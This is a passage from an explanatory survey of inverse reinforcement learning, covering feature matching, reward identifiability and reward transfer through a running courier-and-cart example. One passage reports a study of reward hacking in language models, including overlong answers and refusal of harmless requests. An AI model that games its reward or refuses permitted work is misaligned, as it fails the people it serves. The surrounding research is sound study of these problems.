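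These are worst-case figures, and Abbeel and Ng needed far fewer demonstrations in practice. They tested the algorithm on a 128 by 128 grid divided into 64 regions. Each region was a feature, and a few carried a reward. Moves went in a random direction 30 per cent of the time. The algorithm approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. Another method, which copied the expert's action in cells that appeared in the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere, needed many more.

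### Five ways to drive

Abbeel and Ng's other experiment used a simulated motorway on which the learner's car was faster than all the others. One of the researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some of them deliberately dangerous. The 15 features recorded which lane the car was in, whether it was off the road, and the distance to the nearest car in its lane. After 30 rounds of the algorithm, the researchers inspected the policies and picked one for each style.

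| Style | Time in collision, driver | Time in collision, learner | Time in right lane, driver | Time in right lane, learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.8% | 60.4% |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | 47.0% | 57.6% |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 74.5% |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | 29.1% | 26.7% |
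| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The learner reproduced all five styles recognisably. Nobody had written down a true reward for any of them, so Abbeel and Ng could not measure the loss. The learned weights mostly made sense, with some exceptions. In the first style, for example, the driver preferred the middle lane to the left one, but the weights for the two lanes were almost identical (0.0078 and 0.0077).

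The second style shows that the guarantee does little to ensure safety. The expert's goal was to hit cars, and the learner did about as well as the expert by that standard.

### Doing better than the expert

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, object that Abbeel and Ng's bound keeps the learner's performance from being much better than the expert's as well as much worse, so a learner that matches a poor expert will also perform poorly.

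They treat the problem as a game. The learner picks a policy, and an imaginary adversary picks the weights that make this policy look as bad as possible next to the expert. The learner wants the largest advantage it can secure against the worst choice of weights:

v* = max over policies π of [ min over weights w of w · (μ(π) − μ_E) ]

Syed and Schapire also assume that the learner knows whether each feature is good or bad. For example, it knows that minutes and damage to the lawn are bad, but not how bad. We can then define every feature so that more of it is better, and the adversary may choose only nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

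The value of this game, v*, is never negative, because by a theorem of John von Neumann it stays the same if the adversary chooses first. The learner can then pick the best policy for the chosen weights, and the expert cannot beat that policy. So a learner that plays the game well does at least as well as the expert under the true weights, apart from estimation and optimisation errors. If some policy is better than the expert on every feature, the learner is sure to do better than the expert.

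Suppose a different courier tosses a coin each morning between A and C, averaging 7 minutes and 4 metres of lawn at a true cost of 11. A cart that matches features would do the same. In the game, the cart's best strategy is to take B seven times in nine and C otherwise. It then averages 6.33 minutes and 3.33 metres, which is two thirds of a unit better on each feature, so it beats the courier at any exchange rate between time and lawn. Its true cost is 9.67. Always taking B would lower the true cost to 9, but B is no quicker than the courier's average, so a person who cared only about time would gain nothing.

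The cart could match this courier's averages and still learn a useless reward. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) point out in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that there may be no weights that make a suboptimal expert outperform every alternative, and that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm can then end with all its weights at zero. The learned reward would then score every route the same.

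To play the game, Syed and Schapire's algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then shifts weight towards the features on which this policy does worst relative to the expert, and repeats. The final policy is an equal mixture of all the policies it found. The number of rounds needed grows with ln k, compared with k ln k for Abbeel and Ng's method.

Syed and Schapire compared the two methods in a driving simulator with three features: speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove as fast as possible and ignored collisions, hitting cars 1.1 times a second. Abbeel and Ng's method did the same. The new method drove just as fast but cut collisions to 0.5 a second. It could not slow down to avoid the rest without doing worse than the expert if only speed mattered. Another expert drove slowly and tried to crash and leave the road. Abbeel and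 Ng's method copied this, but the new method drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road.

The new method drove the same way with no expert. Its good behaviour in the second test therefore came from the designers' decision to mark collisions and leaving the road as bad, not from the demonstrations. If a designer marks a good feature as bad, or a bad one as good, the learner can do worse than the expert. Syed and Schapire recommend including both a feature and its negative when it is unclear whether the feature is good or bad. Doing this for every feature reduces v* to zero, and the learner goes back to matching the expert.

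### What the guarantee rests on

Both results require the features to include everything the expert's reward depends on. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) notes that the learner may do worse than the expert if the true reward lies outside the assumed class. Small gaps do limited harm. If a weighted sum of the features can reproduce the true reward to within some error at every step, Syed and Schapire's bound loosens by 2/(1 − γ) times that error, which is 20 times the error when γ = 0.9. A feature that the learner lacks can do much more harm, and *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives a formula for how much.

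The reward must also be linear in the features. Suppose the damage to the lawn equalled the square of the metres crossed in a day. An agent that took C one day in four and A on the others would cross an average of 2 metres of lawn a day, the same as B, but the average damage would be 16 instead of 4. Adding squared metres to the list of features would solve this, but only if the designer thought to include it.

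Even when the reward is linear, an agent that matches the expert's averages may not match how much the expert's results vary. A courier who used a fourth route that always took 7 minutes would have the same average time as one who tossed a coin to choose between A and C, but the second courier would take 10 minutes on half the days. *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching* (2025) extends the guarantee to the full distribution of total rewards, again assuming that the reward is linear in known features.

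The dynamics must also stay the same, because a policy that matches the expert's features in one environment may not match them in another. Finally, the expert must perform well, unless the learner knows enough about which features raise or lower the reward to improve on a poor expert.

### How close this is to imitation

Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, argues that Abbeel and Ng's method imitates the expert directly, even though it uses reinforcement learning. In each round, the algorithm looks for weights that separate the expert from every policy found so far. These weights act as a classifier, a rule for telling the expert from the learner, and the learner then searches for a policy that the classifier would label as the expert's. For example, the cart's first guess, "quicker, with more lawn", describes what the courier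 wants poorly, but it correctly separates the courier from a cart on route A. Christiano concludes that the method will never outperform the expert and will copy every quirk that the features can measure.

The difference matters most when the learner can't do what the expert does. In Christiano's example, a person playing a video game sometimes collects a star, which the learner can't do. The classifier may learn to label whoever collects a star as human. A learner trained to chase stars could then score very few points, even if it was capable of matching the person's score. Christiano suggests that the person should inspect the classifier and stop collecting stars, so that the classifier has to rely on some other difference.

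The same thing can happen to the cart. Suppose the courier can steer round the tight corner on B but the cart's controller can't, which leaves A and C. The mixture whose features are closest to the courier's (7, 2) takes A 66 per cent of the time and C 34 per cent, at a true cost of 10.68. Always taking A has a true cost of 10, although its features are three times as far from the courier's. The bound still holds, but the closer match is the worse policy here.

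Feature matching does have an advantage over behaviour cloning. A small mistake can take a cloned policy into situations the expert never encountered, where it makes further mistakes. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) prove in *Of Moments and Matching* that if a learner matches the expert to within ε per step over T steps, its worst-case loss grows in proportion to εT when it matches features by acting in the environment, and to εT² when it works only from recorded situations. Over 100 steps, that can be a hundredfold difference. But to match features this way, the learner has to try out its imperfect policies during training, in the real environment or an accurate simulator.

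Later methods use a classifier explicitly. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) replaces the weighted sum with a neural network trained to tell the learner's actions from the expert's. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) applies the idea to language models. One model both writes answers and judges which of two answers came from an expert. It learned to reason from expert answers alone. On number puzzles, mathematics problems and poetry, it beat other methods that had no automatic way to check answers. Cai and colleagues also found that a simple judge becomes less useful as the answers improve. If the answers were as good as the expert's, the judge could only guess, and its verdicts would give no information about quality. They therefore had the judge compare answers in pairs and allowed it to declare a tie.

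A classifier can also learn the wrong differences between expert and model text. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that labelling all expert text as good and all the model's text as bad encourages the classifier to recognise style instead of sound reasoning. To counter this, it adds some of the model's text whose answers match the expert's to the good examples, and expert text with deliberate errors to the bad ones.

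Feature matching may be safer because it is close to imitation. In Arbital's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, Christiano argues that a system that imitates a person poorly is still unlikely to pursue a goal hostile to people, and that the harder problem is getting it to perform well. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans would threaten human survival. Feature matching has this advantage only to the extent that the features describe what people do. For example, a cart that matches the courier's minutes and metres could still behave quite differently around pedestrians.

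Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, trained language models to match human-written or reference text on thousands of features taken from inside a frozen copy of the model. If the features are rich enough, only a model that produces the same distribution of text can match them all. Their method solved 54.8 per cent of coding problems, compared with 48.3 per cent for ordinary training on the same examples and 53.5 per cent for reinforcement learning that rewarded code for passing tests. Feature matching also reduced the mismatch with the reference text's features from 0.361 before training to 0.258, while reinforcement learning increased it to 0.442.

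## How much of the reward do perfect demonstrations reveal?

Feature matching lets a learner act well without knowing the true reward, but a learner that has to find out what someone wants needs the reward itself. If such a learner has unlimited demonstrations, knows the dynamics and has the correct behavioural model, it will learn the expert's policy exactly. The only remaining obstacle is that different rewards can lead to the same policy. The feasible reward set contains every reward that would produce the observed policy. The reward is identifiable up to certain differences if the rewards in this set differ only in those ways.

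### An expert who never errs

Ng and Russell described the feasible set for an expert whose every action is optimal and a reward that depends only on the state. Komanduru and Honorio (2019) restate their condition in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Let P_E(s) list the probabilities of each next state after the expert's action in state s, and P_a(s) the probabilities after some other action a. Let V list the total reward that the expert can expect from each state onwards. A reward R is feasible if and only if

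(P_E(s) − P_a(s)) · V ≥ 0 for every state s and every other action a

In other words, no other action would lead to better states on average. The condition depends on R through V. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so V = R + γPV, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's actions. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The condition is therefore a list of linear inequalities in R.

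The all-zero reward always satisfies the optimality inequalities, because the value function V is then zero everywhere and each inequality becomes 0 ≥ 0. Any constant reward also satisfies them, since every state then has the same value and it makes no difference where an action leads. If the reward can also depend on the action, we can fit any expert by giving a positive reward for whatever the expert does in each state and zero for everything else, as *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) describes. Rewards like these are degenerate because they fit the demonstrations perfectly but contain no information about why the expert behaves that way.

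The cart makes only one decision, so its condition is simpler. If the courier always takes B and is always optimal, B must cost no more than either alternative:

B against A: 7 + 2w ≤ 10, so w ≤ 1.5

B against C: 7 + 2w ≤ 4 + 8w, so w ≥ 0.5

A thousand more trips along B would not narrow this range. The range excludes the all-zero reward only because we fixed the penalty for a minute at 1. If the penalties are instead m per minute and l per metre of lawn, the conditions become 2l ≤ 3m and 3m ≤ 6l, and m = l = 0 satisfies both.

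Whether such ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proposes a general test, under which the data are sufficient for a purpose if every reward that fits them gives the same answer. Here the data are sufficient for finding the best of the three routes, because B is best for every w between 0.5 and 1.5, apart from ties at the two ends. They are not sufficient for ranking the routes, because C is better than A when w is below 0.75 and worse when w is above it. The costs of A, B and C are 10, 8 and 8 at w = 0.5, and 10, 10 and 16 at w = 1.5. The STARC distance between these two rewards is 0.87, not far from the maximum of 1, although B is optimal under both.

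Skalse and Abate prove that in every environment larger than a single choice between two actions, some rewards have the same optimal policies but rank other policies differently. A machine that learns the wrong one of these rewards does no harm if it finds the best policy, but if it stops short, it may settle on a policy that scores well under the learned reward and poorly under the true one.

Even finding the best policy requires an expert who shows every optimal action. If the courier picks one of the best routes and always takes it, the all-zero reward remains feasible, and a cart that maximises it could go anywhere. A courier who sometimes uses each optimal route would also take A and C if the reward were zero everywhere, so the absence of those trips rules out the all-zero reward.

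### Picking one reward from the set

Most IRL methods return a single reward, so they need a rule for choosing from the feasible set. Different rules give different answers for a courier who always takes B:

| Rule | Inferred w | A compared with C |
|---|---|---|
| Largest margin | 0.75 | Equal |
| Maximum entropy, with a weak penalty on large weights | Just above 0.75 | A slightly better |
| Prior with all values of w equally likely | 1 | A better |
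| Prior with all values of 1/w equally likely | 0.75 | Equal |
| Centroid | 0.75 | Equal |

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell suggest the largest-margin rule, which chooses the reward that separates the expert's policy most clearly from the alternatives. B beats A by 3 − 2w and C by 6w − 3. The smaller gap is largest when the two are equal, at w = 0.75. The rule therefore makes A and C equally bad, though the courier has given no evidence that they are. Ng and Russell called their criteria "natural heuristics", and Komanduru and Honorio describe them as choices made to obtain a unique solution.

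Maximum entropy methods choose the explanation that adds the fewest assumptions to the demonstrations. They treat routes with higher reward as exponentially more likely and find the weights that make the courier's trips most probable. If the courier always takes route B, larger weights always fit better, so the weights would grow without limit. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that prevents this with a penalty on large weights. For the cart, a strong penalty leads to a much higher w than a weak one, because B takes exactly the average time of the three routes and differs from the average mainly in how little lawn it crosses.

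Ramachandran and Amir instead start from a prior, the probability of each reward before anyone sees a demonstration, and update it on the expert's actions. If all values of w in some wide range are equally likely at first, those between 0.5 and 1.5 remain equally likely afterwards, and their average is 1. But we could just as well describe the courier by how many metres of lawn a minute is worth, which is 1/w. If all values of 1/w are equally likely at first, those that remain average 1.33, which corresponds to w = 0.75. Both priors look neutral, but A is better than C under only one of them.

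A prior that looks neutral about rewards can also favour some behaviours over others. If w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, B has a 50 per cent chance of being the best route before the courier has made any trips, and A and C have 25 per cent each. If the range extends to 10, A's chance rises to 85 per cent. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prove that a common prior, under which all rewards between −1 and 1 are equally likely, can make some policies more likely to be optimal than others.

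They propose a prior that gives every policy the same weight, and then average the feasible rewards to get their centroid. If the expert is optimal, then in each state the expert visits, the centroid is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for every other action, apart from harmless changes of scale. This is the reward for copying the expert, one of the degenerate solutions. For the cart, it gives B a reward of 1 and A and C a reward of 0, which ranks the routes the same way as w = 0.75.

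If the behavioural model is correct, maximising the centroid in the original environment gives a policy that is also optimal under the true reward. Lazzati and Metelli also maximised it in a small grid world where each movement action moved the agent in the opposite direction from before. There, the learner mostly tried to replay the expert's actions, because the centroid averages over all explanations without any knowledge of which are more plausible.

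If a courier whose w is 0.6 and one whose w is 1 both always take B, the designer can't use any rule to distinguish them from their choices, so picking a rule means assuming something about what people want.

### Why mistakes reveal more

Random mistakes remove most of this ambiguity. For an expert who follows the maximum-causal-entropy model, Cao and colleagues give a formula for the whole feasible set:

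R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(S′)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the expert takes action a in state s, and λ is the weight of the bonus for random choices, which acts like a temperature. The function v can assign any number to each state. Each choice of v determines exactly one reward, and under that reward v(s) is the expert's expected total from state s, including the bonus.

The terms in v are potential shaping, with −v as the potential. Every feasible reward is therefore λ times the logarithm of the expert's policy, plus shaping. Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 100 states and 5 actions, there are 500 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 400 independent numbers because the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves 100 unknowns, one potential for each state.

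Cao and colleagues assume that the reward depends only on the state and the action. If it can also depend on the next state, redistribution remains possible too. Skalse and Abate prove that shaping and redistribution are the only ambiguities left, both for this model and for Boltzmann rationality. Neither changes the ranking of policies, so a learner with unlimited data recovers the whole ranking in that environment. The STARC distance between the inferred and true rewards is zero, so the learner can optimise the inferred reward to any degree without running into Goodhart's law. If λ is unknown, the scale of the reward is unknown too, but this is also harmless.

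An expert who never errs shows which action is best but not by how much. Random mistakes show how much worse each alternative is, because worse mistakes are rarer. Suppose a route becomes about 2.7 times less likely for each minute by which it is worse than the best route. If w is 1, the courier takes A on about 26 days in 100 and C on about 4. If w is 0.6, the courier takes A on about 10 days and C on about 32. A courier who never erred would take B every day in both cases.

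Mistakes also rule out the all-zero reward, because a courier who didn't care about minutes or lawn would use all three routes equally often. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses this point to dispute the common claim that IRL is always hopelessly ambiguous. The usual example for that claim is a constant reward, which can explain any behaviour only if the expert never errs.

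However, the extra information depends on the assumption that worse mistakes are less frequent. If the courier takes A more often than C purely out of habit, the learner will infer that the courier cares about the lawn.

It also depends on having enough data to see the mistakes. Suppose a more careful courier becomes 22,000 times less likely to take a route for each extra minute counted against it. With w = 1, this courier takes A about once in 22,000 trips and C about once in 10 trillion. The learner can still recover the full ranking in principle, but in practice it would learn little more than from a perfect courier.

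### How much data this takes

Lazzati and Metelli's bounds show how much harder it is to measure an expert's mistakes than to record optimal actions. Suppose there are 100 states and 5 actions, and even the rarest state on the expert's path appears in 5 per cent of demonstrations. If the expert is optimal, the learner only has to see each state on that path once, and 152 demonstrations are enough to find the centroid exactly with 95 per cent probability. If the expert is a maximum-causal-entropy one, the learner has to estimate the probability of each action accurately. When the rarest action has a probability of 1 per cent and we allow an error of 0.1 in the reward, the bound rises to about 360 million demonstrations. This is a worst-case guarantee, so far fewer may be enough.

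With limited data, small estimation errors can put a reward just outside the feasible set. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, prove that learners cannot estimate the feasible set efficiently when there are very many states, even if rewards and dynamics are linear in known features. They replace the yes-or-no test of membership with a score that measures how far the expert falls short of the best policy under the candidate reward. For the cart, w = 1.6 and w = 0 are both outside the feasible range, but B falls short of the best route by only 0.2 under w = 1.6 and by 3 under w = 0. With this score, the amount of exploration required in the linear setting depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. The method does not resolve the underlying ambiguity, because the all-zero reward still gets a perfect score.

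Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that maximum-entropy methods with linear rewards learn faster than earlier proofs suggested. They measure how much further the learner's distribution of trajectories is from the expert's than it would be with the best reward in the class. Their bound on this error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, while earlier bounds for such methods shrank in proportion to 1/√n. Cutting the bound to a tenth therefore takes 10 times as many demonstrations instead of 100. The squared error in the reward weights also shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but this measure counts errors less when they have little effect on behaviour. More demonstrations will never reveal a change to the weights that has no effect on behaviour.

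### Recovering the reward behind a language model

With language models, unlike with human experts, researchers can compare an inferred reward with the true one. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning on a reward model, a network that has learned from people's judgements to score responses. If researchers train a language model on a known reward, they can try to recover that reward from the model's behaviour alone.

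The behavioural model is also more realistic here than it is for people. The training usually maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. If it succeeds fully, the probability of a response y to a prompt x is proportional to

(original model's probability of y) × exp(R(x, y)/λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. The logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities then gives the reward, apart from the scale λ and a constant for each prompt. The constant is harmless because it raises or lowers all responses to a prompt together.

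Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, used this relationship to study reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what people want. They trained the 7-billion-parameter model Llama-2-7B on five known reward models in turn. To recover each reward, they trained a new network to score one response from the trained model above four from the original. The network never had access to the true scores.

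The recovered rewards ranked responses much as the true ones did, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.89. They agreed with the true rewards on 84 to 88 per cent of pairwise comparisons. Among the top-scoring tenth of responses, where hacking is most likely, the overlap was 89 to 93 per cent.

As a further check, Beigi and colleagues trained the original model again, this time on the recovered reward. GPT-4 judged the retrained model's answers better than the first trained model's in 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no overall preference. In a comparison of methods, retraining on the recovered reward raised the true reward from 2.15 to 4.41, close to the first trained model's 4.55. Training the original model to imitate the first trained model's answers raised it only to 3.78.

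Retraining is a better test than correlation, because it shows what happens when a machine optimises the recovered reward. But the retraining used the same starting model and settings as the original training. Stronger optimisation could still find responses on which the recovered and true rewards disagree. Beigi and colleagues accept that other rewards could explain the same behaviour, and aim only for one that explains how training changed the model.

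They also split the recovered reward into interpretable features to find out which ones had encouraged hacking. In a model that had learned to write overlong answers, they found 22 such features, including ones for repetition and unnecessary caveats. When they penalised the features behind excessive caution in another model, its refusal rate on harmless requests fell from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent. But they needed a few hundred examples of hacking to identify the features, so the method may miss kinds of hacking that nobody has noticed.

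Patel and colleagues tested whether a learner recovers a reward better by concentrating on the hardest cases. They trained small language models, with 135 to 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the known reward. For each model they collected 20,000 pairs of responses, each with one response from before the training and one from after. Standard IRL gives all pairs equal weight. Their failure-aware method requires a clearer separation on pairs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or barely separates. One version identifies these pairs using only the inferred reward, and another also uses the true toxicity labels.

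When Patel and colleagues retrained a model on the inferred rewards, about 6 per cent of its output was toxic with the failure-aware reward, compared with 9 per cent for standard IRL and 4 per cent for the true reward. Other results were less consistent. They measured the distance from the true reward with a form of STARC that runs from 0 to 2:

| Method (maximum-entropy versions) | Accuracy in separating toxic from non-toxic text (AUC) | STARC distance from true reward |
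|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, using true labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, without labels | 0.922 | 0.822 |

AUC is the probability that a method scores a random non-toxic text above a random toxic one. The version without labels was the best classifier, but its reward was the furthest from the true one. Patel and colleagues write instead that it had the lowest distance. A learned reward can therefore get better at sorting examples while moving further from the reward that produced them.

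Patel and colleagues also prove that their stricter requirements shrink the feasible set, which they present as a reduction in ambiguity. But the smaller set may exclude the true reward. For example, if we require B to beat both other routes by at least 1.2 minutes, the range for w shrinks from 0.5–1.5 to 0.7–0.9, which excludes the true value of 1.

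## Does a learned reward still hold in a new environment?

If a task never changes, a good copy of the expert's policy is enough, and there is no need to infer the reward. People want a reward for conditions in which nobody has demonstrated the task, such as driving a different car in a different city. The case for IRL over imitation therefore depends on whether a reward inferred under one set of conditions still leads to good behaviour under another.

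### A new route across the lawn

Suppose the learner has inferred w = 0.55 for the cart, when the true value is 1. Then the university takes down a fence, which opens route D across the whole width of the lawn.

| Route | Minutes | Metres of lawn | Learned cost (w = 0.55) | True cost (w = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 8.1 | 9 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 8.4 | 12 |
| D | 1 | 12 | 7.6 | 13 |

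Among the old routes, the learned weight leads to the right choice, B. With the fence gone, the learner sends the cart along D, at a true cost of 13 instead of 9. This regret of 4 is larger than any choice among the old routes could cause. The true reward and the learner's estimate haven't changed, but the dynamics have. Going straight on where the fence stood used to leave the cart in place, and now it takes the cart onto the lawn.

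A clone of the courier has nothing to copy when B is closed, but after the fence came down it would have kept to B and lost nothing. Before the fence came down, any w between 0.5 and 1.5 led to B. Now w has to be at least 0.6, because any smaller value makes D look better than B. A learned reward is therefore a better guide to new conditions than a copied policy only if it is accurate enough for the choices those conditions offer.

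The new route can also help the learner narrow down w. If the courier always chooses optimally and keeps taking B after the fence comes down, the learner can rule out every w below 0.6.

### Why one environment may not be enough

The cart is an easy case because the same weight applies to every metre of lawn. A learner that has the right features and an accurate w can use them on any campus. Without the right features, a learner has to infer a separate reward for each step, and the old demonstrations may place no limit on how the learned reward ranks policies in the new environment.

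The cart gets stuck on wet grass 10 per cent of the time, and the true penalty is 10 points for getting stuck and nothing for getting through. Redistribution gives other pairs of penalties with the same average of 1 point per attempt, and the learner can't tell which pair is the true one. Suppose the grass then dries a little, and the cart gets stuck 9 per cent of the time.

| Penalty for getting stuck | Penalty for getting through | Average when 10% get stuck | Average when 9% get stuck |
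|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 100 | −10 | 1 | −0.1 |
| 1,000 | −110 | 1 | −10.1 |
| −890 | 100 | 1 | 10.9 |

All four rewards fit the old demonstrations perfectly, but on the drier grass, the third gives the cart about 10 points for every crossing and the fourth takes away about 11.

Skalse and Abate prove that a reward can be indistinguishable from the true one in the old environment and still give any chosen average reward in the new one, for every action in every state whose outcome probabilities differ between the two. A single reward can match all of these choices, which can be made separately for each action in each state. For each one, the rewards for the possible next states must satisfy two equations, one that fixes the old average and one that fixes the new. Both equations can hold at once because the two lists of probabilities differ and each adds up to 1, so neither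 is a multiple of the other. Skalse and colleagues stated an earlier version of this lemma in 2022 and applied it to robots that learn in a simulator whose dynamics differ slightly from the real world.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to move right goes right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability. One reward gives 1 point for any of these moves. Another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If each reward gives leftward moves the same values with the signs flipped, the two rewards lead to identical behaviour on the slippery grid. Once the grid stops being slippery, the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

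Under all three standard behavioural models, the feasible set contains rewards whose STARC distance in the new environment is 1, the maximum, even if the dynamics have changed in only one state.

When the change in dynamics is small, this worst case occurs only with very large rewards. If the penalty for the wet grass cannot exceed 10 points in size, the average at 9 per cent must lie between 0.90 and 1.12, close to the true 0.9. Limiting the size of the reward therefore gives some protection against small changes in dynamics.

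The lemma also relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward can depend only on the state and the action, redistribution is impossible, but potential shaping remains. Shaping by Φ cancels along every path in the old environment. In the new one, each step keeps a leftover of

γ × (old average of Φ(S′) − new average of Φ(S′))

and this leftover can change which policy is best.

A change of discount factor causes a similar problem. Suppose a learned reward wrongly adds 90 points when the cart goes from the gate to the fountain and subtracts 100 when it goes on to the door. For an expert with γ = 0.9, the two errors cancel, since 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0. But a machine that plans with γ = 0.8 gets 90 − 0.8 × 100 = 10 extra points for passing the fountain. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a change of starting point does no harm if the learner knows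 the expert's whole policy.

### Choosing the experiments

If one environment leaves the reward ambiguous, the learner can watch the expert in several. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) ask how many environments the learner would need to identify the reward if it could choose them. They assume that the expert acts optimally and isn't indifferent to everything, and that the reward depends only on the state. They treat rewards that differ only in scale or by an added constant as the same.

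The first result assumes that the learner has complete control over the dynamics. The learner pairs up the states and lets the expert either stay in one state forever or move to its partner. Each experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state. With 100 states, the learner needs about 7 experiments to find the best state and another 7 to find the worst. In each remaining state, the expert then chooses between staying there and taking a gamble that ends in either the worst state or the best one. If the expert accepts the gamble at even odds, the state is worth no more than the midpoint between worst and best. The learner adjusts the odds and offers the choice again, which halves the uncertainty each time. Six more experiments determine every reward to within 0.01 on a scale from worst to best, for a total of about 20. In general, the number of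 experiments grows with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the allowed error.

Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody can rearrange the world this freely for a human expert. In their second setting, the learner must choose from a fixed set of environments. A greedy rule picks the environment where even the expert's least informative behavior would eliminate the largest volume of feasible rewards. The rule needs about n × ln(V/ε) experiments to come within ε of what the best possible strategy can guarantee with n experiments, where V is the initial volume of feasible rewards.

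They tested the rule on a 10 by 10 grid in which the learner could place walls. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The learner saw the expert's whole policy in each maze. After 25 mazes, the greedy rule's largest error on any square averaged 0.27 points, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that chose mazes at random. With a single maze, even the best of the many combinations of maze and settings they tried had a largest error of more than 5 points.

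### Two experts and the rank condition

Often the learner can't choose the environments but has records from more than one. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) work out when records from two environments are enough to identify the reward. They assume that the experts, one in each environment, have the same reward, which depends on the state and the action, and that both follow the maximum-causal-entropy model. They also assume that the learner knows both experts' policies exactly.

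For one such expert, the formula of Cao and colleagues gives the reward apart from an unknown function v, with one value for each state. Two experts give two formulas for the same reward, which must agree for every state and action:

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(S′)] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(S′)]

Here π₁ and π₂ are the two policies, and E₁ and E₂ are averages under the two sets of dynamics. With 100 states and 5 actions, there are 500 equations for 200 unknowns, the values of v₁ and v₂. One unknown always remains undetermined, because adding a constant to the reward changes neither policy. Rolland and colleagues prove that the learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if 2 × 100 − 1 = 199 of the equations are independent. This is called the rank condition, because the number of independent equations is the rank of the system. It depends only on the dynamics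 and discount factors, so a designer can check it before collecting any demonstrations.

The condition is often easy to meet. It held in all 100 pairs of random environments that Rolland and colleagues generated. It also held in a 100-square grid, both when the two experts differed only in how often their moves missed the intended square and when they had the same dynamics but different discount factors. The leftover shaping that makes a reward fail in a new environment also lets a second expert expose the error.

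However, no number of experts is enough if part of the state changes independently of the agent and the rest of the environment, as the weather does. The courier may hate rain but can't affect the weather, so rain lowers the reward of every policy by the same amount and doesn't influence the choice of route. Failing to learn this dislike is harmless as long as the machine can't affect the weather either. But a machine that could turn on the lawn sprinklers would need a reward that accounts for how much people mind getting wet.

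A reward can transfer without being fully identified. Rolland and colleagues find that any reward that fits the first two experts will work in a third environment if and only if watching an expert there would not reduce the ambiguity any further. In a grid with wind, four experts who faced different mixes of wind directions were enough for the learner to act optimally under any other mix, although it never identified the reward.

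Knowing which features make up the reward can remove ambiguity that would remain however many experts the learner observed. In a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random, two experts supplied only 552 of the 799 independent equations needed to determine the reward. When the learner knew that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, capital and investment, it could recover the reward exactly.

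### How different the environments must be

The rank condition is either met or not, so it is unreliable when the learner has only a finite number of demonstrations. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, a good one worth 1 point per step and a bad one worth 0. In the first environment, the agent lands in the bad state 75 per cent of the time whatever it does. In the second, it lands there 25 per cent of the time, except that one action in the bad state makes staying there very slightly more likely.

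The expert's choices make almost no difference in either environment, so the expert acts almost at random in both. A reward with the signs reversed, which favours the bad state, fits this behaviour nearly as well as the true one. The rank condition still holds, because a learner with perfect information could identify the true reward from the tiny effect of one action. In a third environment, an agent in the good state can choose to stay or leave. If it follows the experts' model, it will stay about 66 per cent of the time under the true reward, but only about 36 per cent under the reversed one.

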